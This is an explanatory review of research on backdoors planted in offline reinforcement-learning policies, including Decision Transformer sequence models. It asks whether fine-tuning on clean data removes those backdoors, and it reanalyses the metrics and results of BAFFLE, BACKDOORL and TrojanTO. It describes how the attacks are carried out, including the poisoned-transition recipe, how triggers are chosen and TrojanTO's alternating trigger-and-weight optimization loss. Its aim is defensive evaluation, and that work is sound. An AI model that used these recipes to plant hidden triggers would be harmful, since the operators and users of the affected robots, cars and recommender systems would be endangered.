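# Do Backdoors in Offline-Trained Policies Survive Fine-Tuning on Clean Data?

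## What is a backdoored offline policy, and how is the survival of its backdoor measured?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker wants. Much of the research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, but they can also be planted in policies, which are models that choose a sequence of actions for a robot, a car or a recommender system. A backdoored driving policy might normally stay in its lane but leave it whenever a small white square appears in a corner of the camera image.

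Offline policies learn only from recorded data, which often comes from strangers. An obvious remedy for a suspected backdoor is to keep training the policy on unaltered recordings. The few experiments on this remedy have produced conflicting results. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, found that the backdoor persisted. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, found further training the most effective of the five defenses they tried. The two groups attacked different kinds of policy and measured the outcome differently, so both results need careful interpretation.

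### Learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and the environment answers with a reward r and a next state s′. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of that run is a trajectory. The return is the total reward of an episode. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

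> J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When researchers test a finished policy they usually set γ to 1 and simply add up the rewards.

In the ordinary, online form of reinforcement learning the agent gathers its own experience: it tries something, sees what happens, and updates the policy. Offline reinforcement learning drops the trying. In the setting that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lay out, some other policy, possibly unknown, has collected a dataset once and for all:

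> D = { (s, a, r, s′) }.

Each entry in D is a transition, or one recorded step. The learner trains on D alone and interacts with the real environment only at deployment. This is useful where trial and error is expensive or hurts people, as in robotics, driving and medicine. Some authors call this setting batch reinforcement learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids that name because it can also refer to methods that collect new data between rounds of training.

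An offline learner cannot test actions for itself. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it has no way to find out what would have followed from an action that nobody took in a given state. An attacker benefits from this limitation. If a record falsely shows that an action earned a high reward, an online agent would eventually try the action and receive a lower one. An offline learner has only the record, and *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that the offline setting magnifies the threat for this reason.

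### Three families of algorithm

The simplest way to use the dataset is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to output the recorded action for each recorded state, as one would train a classifier on labeled examples. Behavior cloning ignores the rewards, so it makes sense only if whoever produced the data was good at the task.

Critic-based methods try to do better than the data. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s and then continuing with the policy. A correct critic satisfies

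> Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

where a′ is the action that the policy would choose in the next state. Training pulls the left side toward the right side, so the critic learns partly from its own estimates, and the effect of one recorded reward spreads to the states that lead up to it. The policy then shifts toward actions with high estimated value.

Without new experience this goes wrong easily. The policy may favor an action a′ that the dataset never contains in state s′, and the critic's value for that action is then a guess that nothing corrects. The methods that recur in this literature differ mostly in how they deal with such guesses:

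- CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the estimated value of actions outside the data.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) trains the critic without ever asking it about unseen actions.
- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) lets the policy choose only among actions that resemble the recorded ones.
- TD3+BC takes an existing actor-critic method, TD3, and adds a behavior-cloning term that holds the policy close to the recorded actions.

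All of them protect against the learner's overly optimistic estimates by relying on the dataset. This is sensible if the dataset is trustworthy, an assumption that Zhao and colleagues note is implicit in the methods.

Sequence models such as the Decision Transformer treat the problem as prediction. The Decision Transformer takes the recent states and actions, together with a desired return, and predicts the next action. During training, the desired return at each step is the sum of the rewards that followed in the recording. At test time, the user sets a target return for the episode, and the program subtracts each reward from it after each step. The training loss is the distance between the predicted action and the recorded one, so the method is similar to behavior cloning, but with the desired return as an extra input that lets it distinguish good trajectories from poor ones. Recent textbooks,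 such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cover it alongside CQL and IQL as a standard offline method.

### What a poisoned transition looks like

An attacker who can edit the dataset replaces some ordinary transitions with false ones. In the form that Gong and colleagues use, an honest record (s, a, r) becomes

> (s + trigger, bad action, high reward).

The trigger may be a small patch in an image, or fixed values in a few of a robot's sensor readings. Each altered record falsely shows that the bad action earned a high reward when the trigger was present. A critic trained on enough of these records assigns that action a high value in triggered states, and the policy learns to take it. The rest of the dataset is untouched, so the policy learns normal behavior in other states. The poisoning rate, the share of the dataset that the attacker has altered, is typically 5 or 10 percent in these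 experiments. Higher rates tend to damage ordinary performance, which would reveal the attack.

Gong and colleagues give the bad actions a high reward when they add the trigger. They rejected the alternative of marking the good actions as worthless, because that makes the policy less likely to take the good action without making it more likely to take the bad one.

The three parts of the false record do not matter equally to every algorithm. Behavior cloning does not use the reward, so it learns the backdoor from the false action. Dai and colleagues found something similar in sequence models, where varying the recorded reward had almost no effect on the backdoor. The action does not have to be false either. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, a 2025 work on imitation learning, the attacker changes only the observations and relies on the policy learning a correlation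 between the trigger and an action the demonstrator really took.

An attacker can also take a finished policy, add a backdoor with a little extra training, and pass it on. The original dataset need not be poisoned, so the recipient may have no compromised data to inspect.

Dai and colleagues also distinguish backdoors by the attacker's goal. With a policy-level backdoor, the attacker wants an outcome, usually a low return, and doesn't care whether the robot falls forward or backward as long as it falls. With an action-level backdoor, the attacker wants the policy to take one chosen action, such as a hard left turn, when the trigger appears. The return can be used to test whether a policy-level attack still works, but an action-level attack has to be tested by checking the action itself, because its effect on the return depends on when the attacker uses it.

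### Who trains on clean data, and why

A small robotics firm might download a policy from a public repository, or download a dataset and train a policy on it. It might also have a modest number of trajectories from its own machines, which it trusts. Training the policy a little further on these trajectories would adapt it to the firm's robots, so the firm would have reason to do this even if it had never considered backdoors. In Gong and colleagues' account of the attack, the developer fine-tunes the policy, tests it under normal conditions, and deploys it.

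Another firm may fine-tune in the same way as a precaution. A developer who only wants better performance has good reason to stop once performance levels off, while one who suspects a backdoor might train for longer and accept some loss of performance. Neither knows the trigger, so neither can measure whether fine-tuning has removed the backdoor. All the measurements described below come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

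Here, clean offline fine-tuning means further training of an existing policy on unaltered recorded data, with no interaction with the environment. Two other repairs look similar but need to be discussed separately.

Retraining from scratch starts from random weights. If the user removes every poisoned record first, the new policy cannot contain the backdoor, because it never trains on the poisoned data. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining without the unwanted records as the gold standard for removing the influence of data, against which researchers judge approximate methods that need less computation. But retraining requires the original dataset, a way to identify the bad records, and a full training run. Someone who has only downloaded a policy has neither the dataset nor a way to identify the bad records. That person can still train a new policy on trusted data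 alone, though it may perform poorly if there is little of that data.

Further training in the live environment differs from training on clean recordings because the policy acts and receives the resulting rewards. If the trigger happened to appear, the policy would carry out the bad action and receive a poor reward, which would give training a signal against that action. Clean recordings contain no triggered states, so nothing in them directly contradicts the attacker's false records. Removing a backdoor through live training is therefore only weak evidence that training on clean recordings would remove it.

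### Measuring the damage in returns

Experiments on policy-level backdoors use two measures, clean return and triggered return. The clean return is the average total reward per episode with no trigger. The triggered return is the same average when the experimenter inserts the trigger on a fixed schedule. Returns differ enormously between tasks, so researchers convert them, using methods that are not interchangeable.

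Gong and colleagues first normalize. If x is a return, then

> normalized x = (x − min) / (max − min),

where max is the return of the best policy trained on clean data and min is that of a policy trained deliberately to do badly. They then report the relative change from one normalized return b′ to another, a′:

> relative change = (a′ − b′) / b′.

Max cancels out of the relative change, which equals (a − b) / (b − min) in the original units. The normalization therefore affects it only through the choice of the deliberately bad policy, which sets min.

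Wang and colleagues use a simpler performance drop that needs no bad policy for reference:

> performance drop = (clean return − triggered return) / |clean return|.

They describe this simpler formula as matching the measure in BAFFLE, but the two agree only when min is zero and can otherwise differ widely. For one policy in a simulated driving task, Gong and colleagues report a return of 31 without the trigger and 7 with it, and the deliberately bad driver that sets min scores −143. The trigger therefore reduces this policy's performance by 13.8 percent under BAFFLE's formula and by 77 percent under the simpler one.

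Another weakness of the performance drop, which Wang and colleagues point out, is that its denominator, the clean return, can change. They study backdoors that stay inactive until the data holder deletes certain records and retrains. In one case, a BCQ policy for Walker2d (a simulated two-legged robot), the triggered return hardly changed after deletion and retraining, going from 1,822 to 1,777, while the clean return rose from 1,716 to 2,654. The performance drop therefore rose from about −6 percent to 33 percent, almost entirely because the policy walked better without the trigger. For this reason, they report the absolute drop (clean return minus triggered return) and all the returns used to calculate it.

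After fine-tuning, a change in the performance drop can be mistaken for a change in the backdoor's strength. If fine-tuning improves the clean return and leaves the triggered return unchanged, the drop grows and the backdoor seems stronger. The backdoor can also seem to be going away because fine-tuning has ruined the clean return, which shrinks the drop.

### How much of the gap has closed?

Someone who wants to know whether a repair worked will ask how much of the damage it undid. None of the measures so far answers that directly. The share of the gap closed does:

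> share of the gap closed = (triggered after − triggered before) / (clean − triggered before).

Here "before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning, and "clean" is the clean return before fine-tuning. A value of 0 means the triggered return did not change, and 1 means it rose to that clean return.

This can differ greatly from the relative change in triggered return. For example, suppose two hypothetical policies, A and B, both have a clean return of 4,000, and the deliberately bad policy scores 0. The trigger lowers A's return slightly and B's return substantially. Fine-tuning then raises each policy's triggered return by 8.3 percent.

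| | Triggered before | Triggered after | Relative rise | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3,600 | 3,900 | 8.3% | 75% |
| Policy B | 1,000 | 1,083 | 8.3% | 2.8% |

The repair has mostly worked for policy A and done almost nothing for policy B, but "an 8.3 percent increase" would describe both results equally well.

In general, let d be the relative drop that the trigger caused before fine-tuning, and let R be the relative rise in triggered return after it, both on the normalized scale. Then

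> share of the gap closed = R × (1 − d) / d.

If the trigger originally cut the return by half, the relative rise equals the share of the loss repaired. The relative rise understates the repair if the original cut was smaller and overstates it if the cut was larger. The conversion works only for one policy at a time, so an average of relative rises over several algorithms cannot be converted into an average share. This is a problem because papers often report averages.

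The share of the gap closed has its own faults. When the trigger did little damage before fine-tuning, the denominator is close to zero and ordinary noise can produce almost any value. The share can also count general improvement as repair. Suppose fine-tuning lifts the clean return from 3,000 to 4,000 and the triggered return from 2,000 to 3,000. The formula gives 100 percent, yet the trigger still lowers the return by 1,000 points. The absolute drop after fine-tuning shows that this damage remains, so it should be reported alongside the share.

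### Measuring one chosen action

For action-level backdoors the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the policy does what the attacker wants. With discrete actions this is simple counting. A robot's action, however, is a list of real numbers, one per joint, and the output will practically never equal the target exactly. Dai and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε:

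> attack success rate = share of test episodes in which |actionⱼ − targetⱼ| ≤ ε for every component j.

They run 100 test episodes and show the trigger at a single step in each.

The tolerance ε makes attack success a yes-or-no measure. If ε is 0.1 and the target is 1.0 for every joint, an output of 0.91 on all joints counts as a success, but 0.89 on even one joint makes the attack a failure. Fine-tuning that changes the output by a few hundredths can therefore take the attack success rate from 100 percent to zero while the robot still does almost what the attacker wanted. A low rate after fine-tuning shows that the triggered output has moved outside the tolerance, but not how far it has moved or whether it has moved back toward the normal action. The distance between the policy's triggered and untriggered outputs would be a better measure of both.

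The attack success rate also carries no information about ordinary competence. Dai and colleagues pair it with clean performance relative to a clean policy:

> relative clean performance = average of (return of the backdoored policy / return of the clean policy), with no trigger.

A value near 1 means that the backdoor does not reduce the policy's performance in normal use. The harmonic mean of the two numbers combines them into one score. This score is useful for comparing attacks but less useful for studying repair, because it falls both when the backdoor disappears and when the policy breaks.

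### What a sound test needs

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if the experiment around it lacks the right comparisons. Five of them matter for clean fine-tuning.

- The same trigger, shown to a policy that nobody ever poisoned. A trigger is a disturbance in the input, and it may confuse any policy a little. Gong and colleagues checked: with the trigger appearing every 20 steps, clean policies lost 3.3 percent of their return on average and poisoned ones lost 27.4 percent. Most of the damage therefore came from the backdoor. The 3.3 percent is also a floor, since no removal of the backdoor should be expected to recover it. With action-level attacks the same comparison shows how often a clean policy lands near the target by chance.

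- The clean return, before and after. A low triggered return proves nothing if the policy has stopped working altogether. Zhao and colleagues give a neat example from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with CQL as the algorithm. One attack brought the triggered return down to 29, but the clean return had also collapsed, to 951, against about 2,000 for an unpoisoned policy. Another attack reached a triggered return of 33 with the clean return at 1,941. The triggered returns are almost the same, and only the policy with the healthy clean return has anything that deserves the name of a backdoor.

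- A stated trigger schedule. Experimenters either flash the trigger for one step at regular intervals or hold it for a stretch of consecutive steps, and the choice can decide the result. For one poisoned CQL policy on Walker2d, with a clean return of 3,430, Zhao and colleagues measured a triggered return of 452 with the trigger at every tenth step and 3,166 with the trigger at every twentieth. On the first schedule the backdoor is devastating, and on the second one could overlook it. Even a fixed schedule is less fixed than it looks: as Wang and colleagues mention, an episode that ends early can cut the triggered stretch short.

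- Several training seeds. The seed sets the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce noticeably different policies. Averaging over 100 test episodes, as Gong and colleagues do, evens out luck in the environment and leaves luck in training where it was. Dai and colleagues repeated their main attack experiments with three seeds but ran all their defense tests, fine-tuning included, with one.

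- A policy trained from scratch on the clean set alone. This is the comparison that matters most to the user in practice. If the trusted data suffice to train an equally good policy, there is no reason to rescue the suspect one, and whether its backdoor would have survived becomes an academic question. Fine-tuning earns its place only where the suspect policy has something that the clean data cannot supply by themselves, and the gap in clean return between the two policies shows how much that is.

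## Which experiments found that the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning?

The earliest relevant test is in *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), which predates BAFFLE. It planted backdoors in policies for two-player contests between simulated bodies: a race between four-legged "ants", the same race between humanoids, a blocking game called You Shall Not Pass, and sumo. The trigger is an action by the opponent, in this case standing still for a short while, so the attacker never edits what the victim observes. When the victim sees the trigger, it starts playing to lose.

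To build such a victim, they first trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible by reversing the reward and penalizing every step. They then wrote a simple rule for playing to win until the trigger appears and playing to lose afterwards. They recorded games played under this rule and used behavior cloning to train a single network to copy them. The network has memory so that it can keep losing after the opponent starts moving again. The victim learned only from recordings, although the losing policy was trained with live reinforcement learning.

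To try to repair the victim, they generated 1,000 normal episodes, trained it on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and then played another 1,000 games with the trigger in each environment. The last column below shows the share of the gap closed, calculated from winning rates instead of returns.

| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger, before | Wins with trigger, after | Share of the gap closed |
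|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | −13% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

In Wang, Javed and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning recovered more than half of the wins lost to the trigger in two of the four games, but it did not recover all of them in any game. In the humanoid race, the victim's winning rate with the trigger fell by 4.9 percentage points after fine-tuning. Training for another 500 epochs changed the winning rates by less than 1 percent. They conclude that fine-tuning works only in an "extremely limited sense", which is harsh given the recovery in two games.

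The plateau is the most useful finding here because it rules out stopping fine-tuning too early as the reason the backdoor survived. Too little clean data could still be the reason, since the extra epochs reused the same 1,000 episodes.

The drop in wins in the humanoid race is hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, the trigger raised the victim's ties from 0.7 to 69.3 percent of games and lowered its losses from 52.2 to 20.8 percent. Only winning rates are reported after fine-tuning, so the missing wins could be ties or defeats. Wang, Javed and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would presumably hurt the victim in games without the trigger too, but they don't report its winning rate in those games after fine-tuning. Chance in the games would rarely produce a fall of 4.9 points over 1,000 games, but chance in training might, and they don't report how much the fine-tuning results vary between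 training runs.

They also tested only one version of each trigger after fine-tuning, although a trigger's length can greatly affect how often the victim wins. In the ant race, before any repair, the victim won 40.9 percent of its games when the opponent stood still for 5 steps, but only 5.0 percent when the opponent stood still for 100. A repair that looks more than half complete when tested with a short trigger may therefore look quite different with a long one.

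### BAFFLE's attack

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind Your Data! Hiding Backdoors in Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets*, took the question to offline reinforcement learning proper. This was the first version of *BAFFLE*, and it covered four algorithms. The final version, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, covers nine. They are behavior cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and four others:

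- BEAR keeps the policy's actions within the range that the dataset covers.
- PLAS chooses actions through a generative model of the recorded ones.
- AWAC imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that the critic rates highly.
- SAC-off is an online algorithm, SAC, run on a fixed dataset with no protection against its own guesses.

The four tasks come from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets. In Hopper, Walker2d and Half-Cheetah, the policy controls a simulated robot that has to move forward as fast as it can. In Carla-Lane, it steers a car from camera images.

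The attacker needs bad actions to put into the false records, and which actions are bad depends on the task. Half-Cheetah should run backward, for example, and the car should leave its lane. To avoid designing these behaviors by hand, Gong and colleagues run an ordinary offline algorithm on the same dataset but set it to minimize return instead of maximizing it. They then use the resulting policy's action in each state they want to poison. Recorded data suit this purpose well because they cover many states, whereas a policy trained to fail through live trials would mostly end its episodes at once and see few.

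The high reward in each false record is the 75th percentile of the rewards in the dataset, which is high enough to influence training without standing out. On the robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. In the driving task, it is a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of a 48-by-48 image. The false records replaced 10 percent of the dataset. In the first version, the poisoning lowered clean performance by 3.3 percent on average, although BEAR on Hopper lost about 35 percent.

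### The fine-tuning test

Gong and colleagues poisoned each dataset by replacing 10 percent of it, then fine-tuned the poisoned policies on the clean data they had removed, which had not been used in the original training. This gave them about 200,000 transitions for Hopper, 100,000 each for Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, and 10,000 for Carla-Lane. They fine-tuned for 50,000 updates (the paper calls them epochs), a tenth of the original training, and left every other setting unchanged. They compared each policy's return before and after fine-tuning, showing the trigger for one step in every 20.

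In the final version, the triggered return changed by an average of +3.4 percent on Hopper, +8.1 percent on Half-Cheetah, −0.9 percent on Walker2d and +1.2 percent on Carla-Lane. In the first version, which used four algorithms, the corresponding changes were +3.7, +7.9, −0.5 and +0.4 percent. Gong and colleagues conclude from such figures that fine-tuning "cannot remove backdoors".

The clean records come from the same source as the training data, which in one respect makes the backdoor easier to remove, because the policy doesn't have to adapt to a new robot or driving style while it unlearns the trigger. A real user would seldom have clean data that matches so closely. However, the policy had already trained on nine times as many clean records of exactly this kind and still learned the backdoor.

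The control experiment used the same schedule with clean policies and confirms that the poisoned policies had a backdoor to repair. With the trigger present, clean policies lost 4.0 percent of their return on the robots and 1.3 percent in the driving task, where the patch covers less than 1 percent of the image. Poisoned policies lost 27.4 percent on average.

### How much did fine-tuning repair?

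On Half-Cheetah, an 8.1 percent rise in triggered return after fine-tuning closes nearly 30 percent of the gap between clean and triggered return. Averaged over the nine policies, the normalized clean return there is about 0.83 and the triggered return about 0.65. The rise takes the triggered return to about 0.70, recovering 0.05 of the 0.18 lost.

The same conversion for the other tasks gives much smaller shares.

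| Task | Loss caused by the trigger, before | Change in triggered return after fine-tuning | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 44% | +3.4% | about 4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 22% | +8.1% | about 29% |
| Walker2d | 25% | −0.9% | about −3% |
| Carla-Lane | 13–18% | +1.2% | 5–8% |

These shares are approximate because the losses are ratios of average returns, while the published changes are averages over nine algorithms. Carla-Lane has a range because its loss is about 13 percent for the four algorithms in the first version and closer to 18 percent for all nine.

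The losses in the table are calculated from the returns of the individual policies, because some of the printed averages are wrong. For Walker2d, with the trigger at every twentieth step, the printed average is 1,522, but the nine rows average about 1,613. In the first version, Gong and colleagues also seem to have swapped two entries for Hopper, CQL's clean return and the average over the algorithms. The printed percentages for CQL are correct only if its clean return is 3,530, the figure given as the average. Using the printed averages would change the shares slightly but not the broad picture.

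A bigger problem is that the published Half-Cheetah figure is an average over nine policies, which hides how much each one improved. If fine-tuning had completely repaired the BCQ and IQL policies and done nothing for the other seven, the average rise would have been about 8.4 percent, almost exactly the published figure. An even improvement across all nine could produce the same average. The difference matters to a user who has one policy trained with one algorithm.

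Some of the policies were also poor to begin with. SAC-off on Half-Cheetah had a triggered return of −318, close to the deliberately bad policy's −374, and its clean return was hardly better, so a backdoor had no working behavior to spoil. Such a policy still counts for a ninth of the average, and because its normalized return is close to zero, small changes in return become large percentages. If its triggered return had risen by 41 points, on a scale where the best policy scores 4,706, that alone would have produced an average rise of 8.1 percent.

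The partial repair on Half-Cheetah is probably real and not an effect of one broken policy. The first version does not include SAC-off, and all four of its Half-Cheetah policies ran well, but the average rise was still 7.9 percent, again about 29 percent of the gap.

For the other three tasks, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning had any effect. A separate experiment in the same work gives a rough idea of how much the measurements vary. Gong and colleagues added small random disturbances to the trigger and measured the poisoned policies again, without retraining them. In each robot task the average loss changed by less than 2 percentage points, but individual policies changed much more. On Walker2d, the loss of the IQL policy fell from 34.7 to 15.9 percent, and that of the behavior-cloned policy rose from 59.0 to 72.9 percent. On the same scale, fine-tuning reduced the average loss by more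 than 6 points on Half-Cheetah and by about 2 on Hopper. The Half-Cheetah reduction is clearly larger than the variation in the averages, while the Hopper reduction is barely larger. Neither comparison accounts for random variation between training runs, which could be larger.

### Does the claim hold up?

The headline figures in BAFFLE and the fine-tuning test use different trigger schedules. In the first version, a single burst of 20 consecutive triggered steps lowers performance by 63.6 percent on Hopper, 57.8 on Half-Cheetah, 60.8 on Walker2d and 44.7 on Carla-Lane. The fine-tuning test shows the trigger for one step in every 20. In a robot episode of 1,000 steps, that makes 50 triggered steps, more than twice as many as in the burst, but they do less harm, presumably because the robot recovers between them. The CQL policy for Half-Cheetah, with a clean return of 4,700, scored 4,016 with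 the spaced triggers and 1,710 with the burst. The reported changes after fine-tuning apply only to the milder schedule, so they do not show how much of the damage from the burst would have remained.

Later work suggests that the milder schedule was the sounder choice for the test. Zhao and colleagues reran BAFFLE as a baseline for their own attack. For CQL on Half-Cheetah, the flashes every 20 steps cut the return from 4,695 to 3,814, a somewhat larger loss than in the original experiments. The 20-step burst, which had done the most damage originally, cut it only to 4,576.

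BAFFLE's strength also varied in another replication. Wang, Li and colleagues, who studied backdoors that data deletion switches on, rebuilt the attack with a trigger of six sensor values instead of three and showed it for 10 consecutive steps. Over six combinations of robot and algorithm, the return fell by 16.0 percent on average. It fell by 26.2 percent for TD3+BC on Hopper and not at all for IQL on the same robot. The changed trigger makes a direct comparison with the original unreliable, but the spread matters for anyone planning to repeat the fine-tuning experiment. If the backdoor never took hold, a small drop in return under the trigger after fine-tuning would not show that fine-tuning had removed it. Neither group fine-tuned the policies it had poisoned with BAFFLE, so the fine-tuning result still rests on the original experiment.

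A more serious gap is that neither the caption of Gong and colleagues' chart of returns before and after the repair nor their discussion mentions a clean return for the fine-tuned policies. Without it, the rise on Half-Cheetah could reflect a generally better policy and not a weaker backdoor. General improvement seems less likely, since the poisoning had lowered the clean performance of the Half-Cheetah policies in the first version by only 0.3 percent and left little to recover. Further training can still improve a policy for other reasons, though. A drop in general competence might also have masked some repair on Walker2d.

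The test also used only one set of clean data for each task, one number of updates and one choice of settings, with the learning rate carried over from the original training. This is a fair imitation of routine fine-tuning, but a weak test of what fine-tuning can do when someone is trying to remove a backdoor. Results from a single amount of training can't show whether a backdoor resists clean data or is slowly weakening. On Half-Cheetah, a tenth of the original training closed nearly 30 percent of the gap. Three or four times as much might close most of it, or the repair might level off as it did in the two-player games.

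### What the reviewers asked for

The conference's reviewers accepted BAFFLE, but one of their concerns was that it had not been evaluated against state-of-the-art defenses. In reply, Gong and colleagues tested one more defense, a 2022 method by Bharti and colleagues for reinforcement-learning policies with backdoors. The method filters observations before they reach the policy and does not change the policy's weights. Gong and colleagues concluded that it reduces the backdoor's effect without eliminating it, and conceded that other methods, which they had not tried, might succeed.

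Their table for this defense covers eight of the nine algorithms and gives a return for every policy, whereas the fine-tuning results are averages. The filter's effect varied widely between policies. On Half-Cheetah, it raised BEAR's triggered return from 3,090 to 4,021, closing 92 percent of the gap to the clean return of 4,100. CQL's triggered return on the same robot barely changed (4,016 before and 4,001 after). Over all eight algorithms, the filter closed roughly 15 percent of the gap on Hopper, 20 percent on Half-Cheetah and 14 percent on Walker2d. Fine-tuning was therefore somewhat better than the filter on Half-Cheetah and worse on the other two robots.

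The reply to the reviewers added one method, which partly addresses their complaint about breadth, but it did not extend the fine-tuning test. Fine-tuning for longer on more clean data would have shown more about whether the backdoor can survive a determined attempt to remove it.

### What "largely intact" means in each task

If the clean return stayed where it was, the published averages imply how much harm the trigger could still do after fine-tuning.

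On Hopper, the trigger reduced the normalized return by about 44 percent before clean fine-tuning and about 42 percent after it, so the backdoor remained largely intact. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that the backdoor survives, because the backdoor was powerful to begin with and most of the policies hopped well without the trigger.

On Walker2d, the loss was about 25 percent before fine-tuning and 26 percent after, so the backdoor again survived on average, but several of the policies walked badly. The behavior-cloned policy had a clean return of only 835, compared with 3,596 for the best clean policy. Its poor performance is due more to the recorded data and the algorithm than to the attack.

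The Carla-Lane results only weakly support the claim that the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. The trigger's effect was small from the start, somewhere between 13 and 18 percent, and fine-tuning lowered it by about one point. Several of the policies could hardly drive, so we can learn little from the average about whether a backdoor survives in a policy that drives well. BEAR's clean return was 22, compared with 430 for the best clean policy, and AWAC, PLAS and SAC-off all scored 4 or less with the trigger present.

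Half-Cheetah is the exception, and "largely intact" overstates the result there. The loss fell from about 22 percent to about 15 percent. Leaving aside the roughly 4 percent that clean policies also lose, one routine round of fine-tuning seems to have removed about a third of the damage.

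## When has clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor, and why do the results differ?

Clean fine-tuning worked much better against TrojanTO, an attack that Dai and colleagues designed for Decision Transformers and two related sequence models, than against BAFFLE. Fine-tuning on ten clean trajectories for a tenth of the original training steps cut TrojanTO's attack success rate on Half-Cheetah to 4 percent. On the same robot, fine-tuning with about ten times as much clean data recovered only about 29 percent of the performance lost to BAFFLE's trigger.

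The two results conflict less than they appear to. TrojanTO's attacker wants the policy to take one exact action, and a policy can stop taking that action without returning to its normal behavior. The experiments also differ in when the attacker planted the backdoor, what kind of policy learned it and how the researchers measured the repair.

### How TrojanTO plants its backdoor

The attacker starts with an already trained policy and ten trajectories, about 0.3 percent of the average dataset in these experiments. Dai and colleagues point out that an attacker could collect them by running the policy a few times, as people routinely do to check that a downloaded model works.

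The attacker first discards trajectories that differ too much from the policy's own behavior, because training on failures would damage normal performance. In some of the remaining data, the attacker adds the trigger to the most recent state and replaces the recorded action with the target action. Training then alternates between two kinds of update. One adjusts the trigger's values so that the policy's output moves toward the target. The other adjusts the policy's weights to reduce, in simplified form,

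> loss = (triggered output − target action)² + λ · (normal output − recorded action)²,

where λ sets how much normal behavior counts. Halfway through, the attacker freezes the trigger and trains only the weights. The alternation matters a great deal. When Dai and colleagues optimized the trigger first and the weights afterwards, the average attack success rate fell from 72 to 51 percent.

Clean fine-tuning drops the first term of this loss and keeps the second, so it no longer trains the policy to produce the target output when the trigger is present, or to take the normal action instead.

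Half-Cheetah was a sensible place to test a repair because the attack's average success rate there never fell below 90 percent across three sequence models and three target actions. In other environments, success depended heavily on the target. For a Decision Transformer on Hopper, the attack succeeded every time when the target was 1 on all three joints, but only 2 percent of the time when it was 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2.

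### What did fine-tuning achieve?

Dai and colleagues tested no defenses in the first version of their work, from June 2025. In the revised version, published at ICLR 2026, they compared five, including pruning and state projection, and found that fine-tuning was the most effective.

Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in the original training. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 0.040 and the relative clean performance was 0.917. In the main experiments, attacked Half-Cheetah policies that had not been fine-tuned averaged between 0.98 and 1.00 on clean performance, so fine-tuning may have reduced it slightly, though one run isn't enough to establish that.

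The result covers one task, one training seed and one target action. When the backdoor was planted on Half-Cheetah, its success rate barely varied between seeds, but removal could still vary. The choice of target could matter even more. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues used BAFFLE's method to plant backdoors on Half-Cheetah, and the success rate was 100 percent for a target of 1 on every joint and 42 percent for a fixed random action. If the target affects planting this much, it may also affect removal.

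A success rate of 4 percent is also not zero. It means 4 successes in 100 test episodes, and random variation between episodes alone makes a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 10 percent plausible. Each episode contained only one triggered step, whereas an attacker might show the trigger repeatedly. If each showing had an independent 4 percent chance of success, there would be a 56 percent chance of getting the target action at least once in 20 showings. Real showings wouldn't be independent, since the backdoor may work better in some states than in others, and an attacker could learn to wait for those states.

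### Missing the target without returning to normal

Dai and colleagues report that the trigger still changes what the robot does after fine-tuning. The triggered output usually falls outside the tolerance around the target action, but it stays close to the target.

Half-Cheetah, for example, has six joints. Suppose that the normal action in some state is 0 on every joint, the attacker's target is 1 on every joint, and an attack succeeds only if every joint is within 0.1 of the target.

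| Policy | Triggered output | Success? | Average distance from normal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.95 on all six joints | Yes | 0.95 |
| After, case A | 0.85 on all six joints | No | 0.85 |
| After, case B | 1.00 on five joints, 0.85 on one | No | 0.975 |
| After, case C | 0.05 on all six joints | No | 0.05 |

If the policy behaved this way in every test episode, the attack success rate would fall from 100 percent to zero in all three cases, but only case C should count as a removal. In case A, fine-tuning undid about a tenth of the displacement, and in case B it left the triggered action further from normal than before.

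Because every joint must hit the target, the measure gets stricter as the number of joints grows. If each joint landed within the tolerance 58.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would do so in only 4 percent of tests, the rate Dai and colleagues measured after fine-tuning. On Hopper, which has three joints, the same accuracy per joint would give a success rate of 20 percent. The joints of a real robot don't vary independently, so this calculation can't recover what happened in the experiment, but a rate of 4 percent is compatible with a trigger that still pushes most joints to the attacker's values most of the time.

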